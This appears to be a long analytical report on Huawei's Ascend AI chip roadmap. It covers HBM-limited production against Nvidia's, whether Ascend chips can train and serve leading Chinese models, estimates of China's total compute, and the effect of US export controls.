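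Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Huawei could make chips equivalent to just under a million H100s using only Chinese HBM. Nvidia would make the equivalent of nearly a hundred million, so Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. Even at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, Nvidia's output would be more than 20 times as large. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output would be higher, at 3.2% of Nvidia's.

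Memory supply accounts for most of the gap in 2026, but by 2028 arithmetic per gigabyte matters almost as much. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, which makes the overall gap nearly 200 times. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 while Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte grows to about 9 times, leaving an overall gap of around 100 times. The 960DT doesn't reduce that advantage, because it does the same arithmetic per gigabyte as the standard 950DT. Huawei could raise the ratio by putting less memory beside each logic die, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC.

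Smuggling more HBM would increase Huawei's output without bringing it near Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei would then make about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI regards smuggling on that scale as implausible.

In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for domestic memory, China would start two million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, 12–18% of what Nvidia would make in 2028. Epoch AI assumed that the Ascend 980 would reach 16 PFLOPS at FP4, which would normally mean about 8 at FP8. Huawei's September roadmap raised the FP4 target to 28 but set FP8 at 7.2. The new plan would therefore slightly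 lower the estimate in H100-equivalents, although the chip would be much faster for models that can use 4-bit numbers.

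## Can leading AI models be trained and run on Ascend chips?

Developers can run leading Chinese models on Ascend chips for large numbers of users, and DeepSeek already does. It is less clear whether they can train such models on Ascend. Chinese companies have completed very large training runs on domestic chips, but there is no public evidence that anyone has trained one of China's best models on Ascend from start to finish. On any hardware, training a model is harder than running one, and weaknesses in Huawei's software make training on Ascend harder still.

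### Why training is harder than inference

A company serving a model to users runs many separate copies of it, each on a small group of chips. If a chip fails, the company sends the affected users to another copy. A training run, by contrast, is a single calculation that lasts weeks or months. Its tens of thousands of chips have to start each step together, so one slow or broken machine can hold up all the others.

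At that size, failures are routine. If each chip broke down once every five years on average, a group of 128 chips serving users would have a breakdown about every two weeks, but a training run on 50,000 chips would have one about every 53 minutes. Developers therefore periodically save the model's state as a checkpoint and restart from the latest checkpoint after a failure. Saving, restarting and repeating the lost work all take time.

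Training also needs more software. Inference only runs the model forwards, but training must also work out how to change every parameter. This extra step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward run and needs its own kernels, which are small programs that each carry out one operation efficiently on a particular chip. Numerical errors are more dangerous in training too, because they alter the parameters and so affect every later step, whereas in inference a faulty calculation may spoil one answer.

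Companies use "training" for several jobs. Pre-training is the long first run, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training then refines the model, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and software rewards the good ones. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, points out that most of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating answers, which makes it closer to inference. A company can therefore truthfully say it used Ascend chips in training a model even if it did all the pre-training on Nvidia chips.

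### What CANN lacks beside CUDA

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework, and rely on the chipmaker for the software beneath it: kernels, a compiler, and libraries that move data between chips. Nvidia's version of this software is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN.

Nvidia's CUDA software is about twelve years older than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025) reported that developers often described CANN as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Few outside tools supported it. Huawei sent teams of engineers to large customers, including Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek, to help them move their training code from CUDA and keep it running.

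Developers also have to adapt each new technique for Ascend, because most AI software is written first for Nvidia's chips. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes this work for a model that interprets and generates images. One imported module redirected PyTorch's CUDA calls to the Ascend chips, so the developers didn't have to edit every reference to CUDA in the model files. But the image decoder depended on an attention library that did not exist for Ascend, and the mixture-of-experts code used a kernel written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs. The developers had to rebuild both parts with Huawei's own kernels.

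Huawei has been trying to reduce this work. It began publishing CANN's source code in August 2025, according to *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026). Huawei also supports the common open-source tools. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from the makers of the widely used inference program vLLM, explains how to run that model on one or several Ascend machines.

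The Ascend 950 is easier for CUDA programmers to understand than older Ascends. Those chips mainly used SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which the programmer arranges a block of numbers in the chip's local memory and applies one instruction to the whole block. CUDA uses SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which the programmer writes the steps for one item and the chip carries them out for thousands of items at once, even if the data are scattered or some items need different steps. The 950 supports both. CUDA programmers can therefore write kernels in a familiar way, but they still have to compile the code for Ascend and tune it to a different arrangement of cores and memory.

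The progress is clearest in inference. When DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, only Nvidia's software could run them properly on the first day, Shan and colleagues write. When V4 came out on 24 April 2026, both Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN were ready. AMD's software was not, and its MI355X chip produced only one or two tokens a second for each user for the first few days. Within 26 days, AMD's engineers had raised the chip's throughput more than a hundredfold. A software gap can therefore make a good chip nearly useless, but a few skilled engineers with a clear target can close much of it in a month. Huawei had the advantage of working with DeepSeek before the release, and it may not give other developers the same attention.

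### The training record

The table lists the main attempts since 2025. Utilisation means the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into the model's own calculations.

| Model | Work done on Chinese chips | Chips | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (Huawei) | pre-training | about 6,000 Ascends | completed at about 30% utilisation | Huawei's report |
| DeepSeek R2 | attempted training | Ascend | no completed run; DeepSeek went back to Nvidia | outside accounts |
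| DeepSeek V4 | some training, stage unknown | Ascend | released in April 2026 | Huawei's statement |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | post-training by a team that included Huawei | Ascend 910C | completed | the team's statement |
| LongCat 2.0 (Meituan) | full training run | more than 50,000, probably Ascend 910B or similar | completed without a rollback | Meituan's statement; chip type inferred |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro (Huawei) | all pre-training | Ascend 910B | released in August 2026 | Huawei's statement |
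| Intern Lumina U2 | all training | Ascend | completed by October 2026 | the developers' paper |

DeepSeek's R2 is the best-known failure to train a model on Ascend chips. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek, but they still could not complete a training run. That attempt came before the Ascend 950. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, which the older Ascend chips do not support. The 950 does support it, but switching to the 950 does not by itself fix crashes or slow communication between chips.

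Huawei says V4 was trained partly on its chips. Quartz (2026) notes that the split between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is unknown, and Cunningham adds that Huawei did not specify which stage of training used its chips. Most of what Huawei announced at the launch concerned inference. The South China Morning Post reported its claim that the whole range of Ascend supernodes was "fully adapted" to V4 for inference. A research team that included Huawei later said it had completed post-training of V4-Pro on the 910C, according to OODA Loop's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in major leap for China's AI self-reliance*. Post-training is a form of training, but it takes far less work than building a model from scratch.

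The strongest evidence that Ascend chips can handle large-scale training comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Meituan didn't name the chips, but said they had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham concludes that this rules out the 910C and the 950 series and points to the 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or a comparable Chinese chip. The largest known training run on domestic chips therefore probably used a Huawei design from 2022, although it is only an inference that Huawei made the chips.

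The parameter count makes the run sound larger than it was. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. A standard approximation puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the total would have been 33 times as large. Cunningham assumes 30% utilisation, as in Huawei's Pangu Ultra run, and estimates that 50,000 chips of the 910B class would need about 33 days. The length of the run depends heavily on the share of time the cluster spends making progress rather than recovering from failures. At the 910B's speed on 16-bit numbers, the run would take about 27 days if that share were 75%, and 51 days if it were 40%.

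Meituan says that it never had to roll LongCat back to an earlier state and that the error rate never jumped beyond recovery. If so, its engineers can keep a very large domestic cluster running, which DeepSeek and Huawei failed to do with R2. But Meituan has not published the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate, so outsiders can't tell what it cost. LongCat also isn't a leading model. It scores near Google's lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on third-party benchmarks.

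Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026) reports that Huawei says it pre-trained openPangu-2.0-Pro, a model with 505 billion parameters, entirely on 910B chips. Outsiders can test the published model but can't tell from its parameters which chips it was trained on. Huawei also has engineers who know every layer of its software, so its success is weaker evidence that an ordinary customer could do the same.

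### DeepSeek's live service

The evidence for inference is much better because DeepSeek depends on Ascend for part of its business. According to Shan and colleagues, it has served some of its official V4 traffic on Huawei's chips since release day. A limited supply of chips held it back at the time, and Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to lower V4-Pro's price once Huawei was producing more Ascend 950s.

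According to a leaked transcript that circulated online in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in a private session that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Bloomberg then reported that DeepSeek had paused a funding round and that Liang was frustrated about the disclosure. This suggests that the transcript is genuine but does not confirm its numbers.

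Cunningham considers four Ascend chips to one Nvidia chip a fair ratio for inference, and the ratio rises to eight or ten to one for training at the largest scale. The article estimates that a GB300 has about three times the inference throughput of a 950DT and uses about the same energy per token. These figures are modelled, not measured on matching systems. The article also estimates that 16,000 Ascends serving mostly the smaller V4 Flash could handle 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, compared with demand of 3 to 10 trillion for DeepSeek's paid services. Even the leaked allocation could therefore plausibly meet all of that demand.

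On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published figures from its live service along with the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports DeepSeek's statement that Ascend 950 hardware already handles substantial live traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens. Half received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each user's answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

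Those speeds are good, but the workload made them easier to reach. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the system already had stored results for 97.2% of the input, for example from earlier turns of the same conversation, so it had to process only about 2,800 of the 98,000 tokens afresh. DeepSeek therefore gives two speeds for reading input, 26,000 tokens a second per chip without the stored results and 930,000 with them. The first is the better measure of the chip. The article's headline gives 138 tokens a second as the speed of a single chip, but that is the speed of one user's stream, and a chip serves many users at once.

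DeepSeek calculates that each chip brings in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a 950DT card running constantly would take about three months to earn back the 250,000 yuan that Huawei was quoting in September, before the cost of servers, electricity and staff. Commercial inference on Ascend therefore looks viable even after the price rises. DeepSeek has not said what share of its traffic runs on Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's inference program, DeepInfer, has supported both companies' hardware since its first release on 20 October. The December version also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

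The 160,000 or more 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install in Inner Mongolia are also for inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. The order is at least half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

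A cluster of that size would easily be large enough for training. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pre-train a model like Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in about 49 days. DeepSeek may simply need the capacity for its users. Still, it has worked closely with Huawei and knows the 950 as well as any customer, yet it plans to buy more than 150,000 chips sold for "decode and training" and use them only for decode.

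### Will scarcity improve the software?

Epoch AI describes how wider use of Ascend chips could strengthen Huawei's position. Leading AI companies have done much to improve Nvidia's software. They push Nvidia's chips to their limits and discover what slows them down, and Nvidia then fixes the problem in software or in the next chip. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they have a strong incentive to do the same for Huawei. Better software would make Ascend more attractive, so developers would use it more and find more problems to fix. Chinese developers also publish more of their designs than their American rivals, which could give Huawei earlier notice of what future models will need.

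Shan and colleagues write that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Ascend. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released programming tools for Ascend that it had developed with Huawei's support. The two companies also worked together on a system of 128 Ascend 950s (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*, 2026). The release included Ascend support for TileLang, an open-source language that DeepSeek considers simpler than CUDA. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) write that Huawei supplies chips DeepSeek cannot otherwise get, while DeepSeek supplies the demanding work Huawei lacks. They call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2028, or even 2027.

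Epoch AI disagrees about CANN's maturity. It considers CANN years behind CUDA and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. In 2025, ByteDance and Tencent said they planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep Nvidia's for training, according to Blablová and Rahman. A year later, Cunningham found that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appeared to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs.

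The two assessments conflict less when training and inference are considered separately. SemiAnalysis's evidence is mostly about inference, where DeepSeek's live service supports it, while Epoch AI's main example is a failed training run. The loop also works best for the jobs that customers actually run. Faster matrix kernels and communication libraries help with both training and inference, but a fault in recovering 50,000 chips after a crash will appear only when someone trains at that scale. Huawei will learn about such faults slowly as long as labs keep their best training work on Nvidia's chips.

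Nvidia's absence could change that. Its licensed shipments are halted and large foreign data centres are harder to use, so some labs may soon have to train on Ascend. This would strengthen the loop, but it would also bring delays and failed runs. Huawei won't keep all the benefit, because TileLang and DeepInfer support several kinds of chip, and code that is easy to move from Nvidia to Huawei can also be moved back or to another Chinese supplier.

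### What the 960DT would have to show

The most convincing evidence would be an outside developer completing a pre-training run on Ascend chips for a model that ranks with China's best. Cunningham estimates that the final training run for Kimi K3 would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 49 days on 50,000 950DTs. These figures imply that the cluster would achieve only about 11% of its peak FP8 speed. At the same 11%, 25,000 960DTs could finish the run in the same time. Huawei could probably make that many in 2027, so the number of chips would not rule out a run of this size.

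Utilisation and reliability are much harder to predict. Software improvements that raised utilisation from 11% to 22% would speed up training as much as the 960DT's doubling of chip speed. The faster chip would be little help if the cluster kept failing. A useful account of the run would therefore give its duration, number of chips, utilisation and time lost to failures, all of which Meituan omitted or gave only in part. It would also cover whether the developer trained in FP8, the format for which the 960DT's speed is advertised, and whether the model learned as well as it would have on Nvidia's chips.

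A lab that wants to rely on the chip would need more than one successful training run. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a new model, and that experiments and smaller trial models take up most of the rest. Researchers constantly change their code during that work, so they need software that can handle unfamiliar operations without help from Huawei's engineers. The clearest sign that CANN can do this would be a lab choosing the 960DT for its main training run despite having enough H200s.

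Evidence of that kind is unlikely before late 2027, since the 960DT's SuperPoD is not due until the second half of that year. The first large training runs on the 950DT will provide an earlier test of how much of the R2 problem Huawei has solved.

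## Would the Ascend 960 change the AI race in 2027?

The 960DT could change the AI race only by adding noticeably to the computing power Chinese companies already have. How much it would need to add depends on what the US and China are racing for, and "the AI race" can refer to at least three contests.

The contest to build the best model depends most on how much computing power one lab can gather, while the contest to serve the most users depends most on the national total, because every answer takes chip time. Computing power matters less in the contest to spread a country's technology, because anyone can download a published model and run it on their own chips.

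### Where China's computing power comes from

Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk in spring 2026, is the most complete public count of China's compute. It adds up the chips that Chinese companies have made, bought, smuggled in or rented abroad, and converts them into H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
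| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller.

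The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. About 1.5 million H20s provide nearly half of the legally imported computing power. The count excludes the H200s that reached China later in 2026. Huawei's 910B and 910C make up more than three quarters of the domestic total. Other Chinese designers have sold many chips, but their chips are weak. Alibaba's T-Head, for example, had sold about 470,000, with the combined computing power of only 70,500 H100s.

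Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. About 250,000 of these come from two cases, one against employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other against the Singaporean data centre company Megaspeed. Epoch AI discounts some allegations as false or overstated, then scales up the rest on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles.

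The smuggling estimate depends most on the assumed detection rate. The true total is not far above the known cases if investigators find four fifths of smuggling, but several times higher if they find a tenth. Customs records suggest that the trade is large. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate instead of Zakaria's would put China's total at about three million.

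Two other figures are close to Zakaria's. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models seem to need and also got about 2.8 million, though Corvino admits that both counts could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit calculations, the usual basis for Chinese official totals, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

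### The largest source is abroad

Rented chips are the largest item in the count and the least certain. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount between 670,000 and nine million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. The higher figure is an upper limit, covering everything the world's cloud providers could have rented out after serving the leading American labs. King thinks the true amount is probably near the lower figure if the reports are accurate.

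Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a single $1.2 billion contract that gives Tencent the use of 15,000 B200s in Japan, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. It also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. This weakens Zakaria's view that distance makes rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. The chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with one another, but they can all be in the same building in Malaysia while the engineers work in Beijing.

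Remote access was mostly legal until November 2026. The US Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new licence requirement narrows that exemption considerably. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) names Megaspeed as a suspected seller of remote access to Chinese companies. Epoch AI lists Megaspeed under smuggling, because the firm imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than its known sites seem to hold. The same importer can therefore supply chips for both remote access and smuggling, and closing one channel may push chips into the other.

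### The American total

Sales of leading American-designed AI chips had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and King attributes around 16 million of them to American cloud companies. China's 2.8 million is roughly a sixth of the American cloud companies' total. The two figures overlap because some of the chips Chinese companies rent belong to American clouds. If only chips inside China are counted, the ratio is about one to nine.

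Google's own chips come to almost four million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, more than the central estimate for all of China. Individual labs are a better comparison for the race to build the best model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. OpenAI therefore had about as much computing power as all the AI chips in China combined, which dozens of companies share.

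The gap in AI computing power between the US and China widened in 2026. Huawei's output of about 880,000 H100-equivalents would raise China's total by nearly a third. Nvidia's output of 23 million, most of which goes to American companies, would more than double the world's stock.

### One of China's largest AI sites

Huawei's data centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives a sense of the physical scale of these totals. Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate its computing power for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

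Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The type, size and number of a building's cooling units show how much heat it can remove, and so how much computing equipment it can run. They left out one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The remaining four buildings could support up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Water vapour above a tower and blurred fan blades suggested that the buildings were in use, except for one that they expected to open by December 2026.

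They then estimated which Ascend chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. From this, they estimated that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. They believe only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed this one.

The Chinese site at Horinger has roughly 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Given the uncertainty about Horinger's capacity, the share could be between 3% and 12%. Cottier and Bye project that Horinger will remain far behind until at least 2028. The 960DT alone would not change that. Replacing every Ascend now at Horinger with a 960DT, if the power supply allowed it, would bring the site to about 113,000 H100-equivalents, or 10% of what Colossus 2 has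 today.

### Plenty of electricity, too few chips

China has an advantage in power and construction. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that Chinese builders routinely finish 100-megawatt data centres in under 12 months, with few of the power shortages and local protests that slow American projects. China's grid companies plan to spend more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030.

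Everlyn and colleagues count over 24 gigawatts of data centres in China, compared with 56 in the United States at the end of 2026. That gives China 43% of the American total, a much larger share than it has of the chips. Another 20 gigawatts have delivery dates. But the count covers data centres of every kind, many of which suit ordinary websites and company records better than AI, and much of the space is empty.

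China's power advantage helps only up to a point, because more power stations would not make much difference until there are more chips to run. If Horinger's four buildings are the same size, the three in use have about 215 megawatts and provide about 380 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 920 for OpenAI at the end of 2025. Chinese operators using Ascend chips therefore need more than twice the electricity for the same peak computing performance, which they can accept because power is cheap and plentiful. Even at Horinger's low density, all the AI chips inside China would need less than five gigawatts, a fifth of the capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count.

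Electricity can still limit a single site, as Huawei's Liao Heng said in September. A national surplus doesn't guarantee a gigawatt at one location, and a lab competing for the best model wants its chips close together.

### When could a model trained on the 960DT appear?

After a launch in the first quarter of 2027, Huawei has to make the chips in quantity and the customer has to install and test them before training can begin. King allows three to six months for testing and commissioning, and Cottier and Bye assume four months between sale and use. Post-training and checks before release add more time.

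The table applies these delays to a training run the size of the one for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Such a run would take about 49 days on 25,000 960DTs at the utilisation estimated earlier. The delivery dates and the time for post-training are assumptions.

| Step | Fast | More likely | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 chips delivered | June 2027 | November 2027 | February 2028 |
| Cluster ready | September 2027 | March 2028 | August 2028 |
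| Pre-training finished | November 2027 | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| Model released | January 2028 | July 2028 | February 2029 |

In the fast case, the lab builds its cluster from ordinary servers instead of waiting for the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, and the run suffers no serious failures. In the more likely case, the lab uses six SuperPoDs, which Huawei plans to sell from the third quarter. The new timetable brings the SuperPoD forward by at most one quarter, so a lab that waits for it gains at most three months, not nine.

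A leading model pre-trained on the 960DT is therefore very unlikely to appear in 2027. A developer could still use a few thousand of the chips to post-train an existing model and release it that autumn.

### What nine months add to China's total

With the new date, Huawei can put scarce HBM into 960DTs instead of 950DTs for three quarters of 2027. Under the earlier projection, it would have nearly 80 million gigabytes of Chinese HBM that year. If that supply arrived evenly, 60 million gigabytes would be available in those nine months, enough for about 208,000 960DTs. Output will probably rise during the year, so the real number should be lower.

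| What limits Huawei | Chip that the 960DT replaces | Change in 2027 output (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | standard 950DT (144 GB) | none |
| HBM | smaller 950DT (96 GB) | about 100,000 less |
| Packages or server parts | either version | about 100,000 more |

Even the gain in the last row would add less than 4% to China's 2.8 million and equal less than 0.5% of Nvidia's 2026 output. Only about half of the gain would be in use by the end of 2027, because chips sold after August would still be waiting for installation. Memory is the most likely limit, so the best guess is that the gain would be close to zero.

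The 960PR attracted less attention but could add as much compute, even though it is only one quarter early. If Huawei made it at the same rate as the 950PR in 2026, a quarter's production would add about 95,000 H100-equivalents, provided SMIC could supply twice the logic silicon.

Decisions in Beijing and Washington could change Chinese companies' computing power far more than either chip. If Reuters' figure of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is right, Beijing could add 600,000 H100-equivalents by releasing them, six times the best case for the earlier 960DT. Washington could remove even more by refusing licences to the foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with about a million H100-equivalents. A forecast of China's computing power for 2027 therefore depends more on those two decisions than on Huawei's release schedule.

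### The best model

Chinese labs are closer to American ones in model quality than in computing power. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, ran DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

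Then Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, it ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in rankings by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only the two newest American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Washington think tank the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. The State of AI Report notes that Stanford's 2026 AI Index had also judged the performance gap effectively closed.

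Harder tests make that look premature. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, in which K3 did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. CAISI cautions that its score for K3 rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, may explain the uneven results. A distilled model can learn to imitate good answers to common questions and still fail at long, unfamiliar tasks. American developers have also released stronger models since July, so K3's near-parity applied only to the models available then. A lag of four to eight months still seems the best estimate, though it varies widely by subject.

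That lag is shorter than the gap in chips would suggest. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a lab with a sixth of a rival's computing power is about 15 months behind, roughly twice the average lag that Epoch AI measures. The comparison is crude, but it supports the view that Chinese labs get more out of each chip. They can follow methods that others have already shown to work, and they share many of their own. Anthropic credits Chinese labs with talent but attributes the rest of their progress to large-scale distillation and loopholes in the export controls. Anthropic competes with these labs and favours tighter controls, so its account is hardly neutral, but rented and smuggled chips do make up about half of Zakaria's total.

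Efficiency can only partly make up for a shortage of chips. American labs can adopt published techniques and apply them on many times more hardware, and a lab with few chips can test fewer new ideas. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a trip to several Chinese developers including Moonshot, concludes that "compute shortages are holding back Chinese AI". If so, the 960DT could help Chinese labs keep pace in 2028, once they have enough of the chips. It will not decide which country has the best model in 2027, because no lab is likely to finish training a leading model on it by then.

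### Whose technology spreads

Chinese models are already spreading without the 960DT. American startups and some of the country's largest companies have adopted them to cut costs, Fortune (2026) reported after Kimi K3's release. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in its comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 was up to 53% cheaper on those five and up to 41% more expensive on the other two.

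Quality is no longer much of an obstacle either. The best models with downloadable parameters, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A company in Ohio that downloads a Chinese model will usually run it on Nvidia's chips, so Chinese models can become more widely used abroad without Chinese chips doing so.

For the hardware, an earlier 960DT changes almost nothing in 2027. Huawei cannot fill its domestic orders and has no plans for a full international launch. Chinese cloud companies are expanding abroad faster than Ascend is. Everlyn and colleagues expect these companies' leased overseas data centre capacity to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly four gigawatts. If Washington keeps advanced Nvidia chips out of those data centres, the companies may eventually want Ascends there. If Huawei had chips to spare,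 it could then export them without having to win foreign customers.

### Serving more users

The case for the 960DT is strongest in inference, where memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed. Its bandwidth is nearly three times that of an H100. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei produces with Chinese HBM in 2026 to have the combined bandwidth of 0.3 million H100s, rising to 2.8 million for those produced in 2028.

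There is certainly demand for AI chips in China. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues, compared with around a billion people who use OpenAI's products. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and all three spent more cash than they brought in.

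Cunningham's estimate for DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends implies that each can handle roughly 0.7 to 1.1 billion tokens a day. If a 960DT could handle twice that, 208,000 of them could process about 290 to 440 trillion tokens a day, more than half of the 500 trillion that David Wang gave as China's current daily use. This calculation is favorable to the chip because it assumes that most of the work runs on DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash, and larger models need several times as much computing per token. It still suggests that a couple of hundred thousand good inference chips could make a real difference to Chinese users, even though they would be very few compared with Nvidia's output.

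Most of that benefit would come from the memory, whichever chip Huawei put it in. The earlier launch mainly helps companies that want fewer, faster chips, which they could be using to answer users' questions by autumn 2027. The number of people China's AI services can reach that year will depend far more on how much HBM CXMT delivers.

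## Does the roadmap show that US export controls have failed?

The controls have failed to keep Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia, and a firmer Ascend timetable will make that harder to reverse. But they have held down China's computing power, because Huawei's chips are still slower than American ones and made in smaller numbers. Which result matters more depends on the purpose of the controls, and American officials, lawmakers and companies have never agreed on that.

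### What the controls were meant to do

One aim of the controls is to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire describes the goal of the October 2022 rules as "hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale". By this measure, the controls succeed if China has fewer chips in total, including those not made by Huawei, than it would have had without them.

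The controls also aim to keep American AI ahead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that China could have far fewer chips overall and still match the United States if it gathered enough for a single lab, much as a country can deter a rival that has more nuclear weapons. Harithas expects each leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, and sees the controls as a way to raise the cost of competing rather than as a perfect embargo.

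Others want to slow China's chip industry itself. In June 2026, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's technological edge (Associated Press, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, ABC News, 2026).

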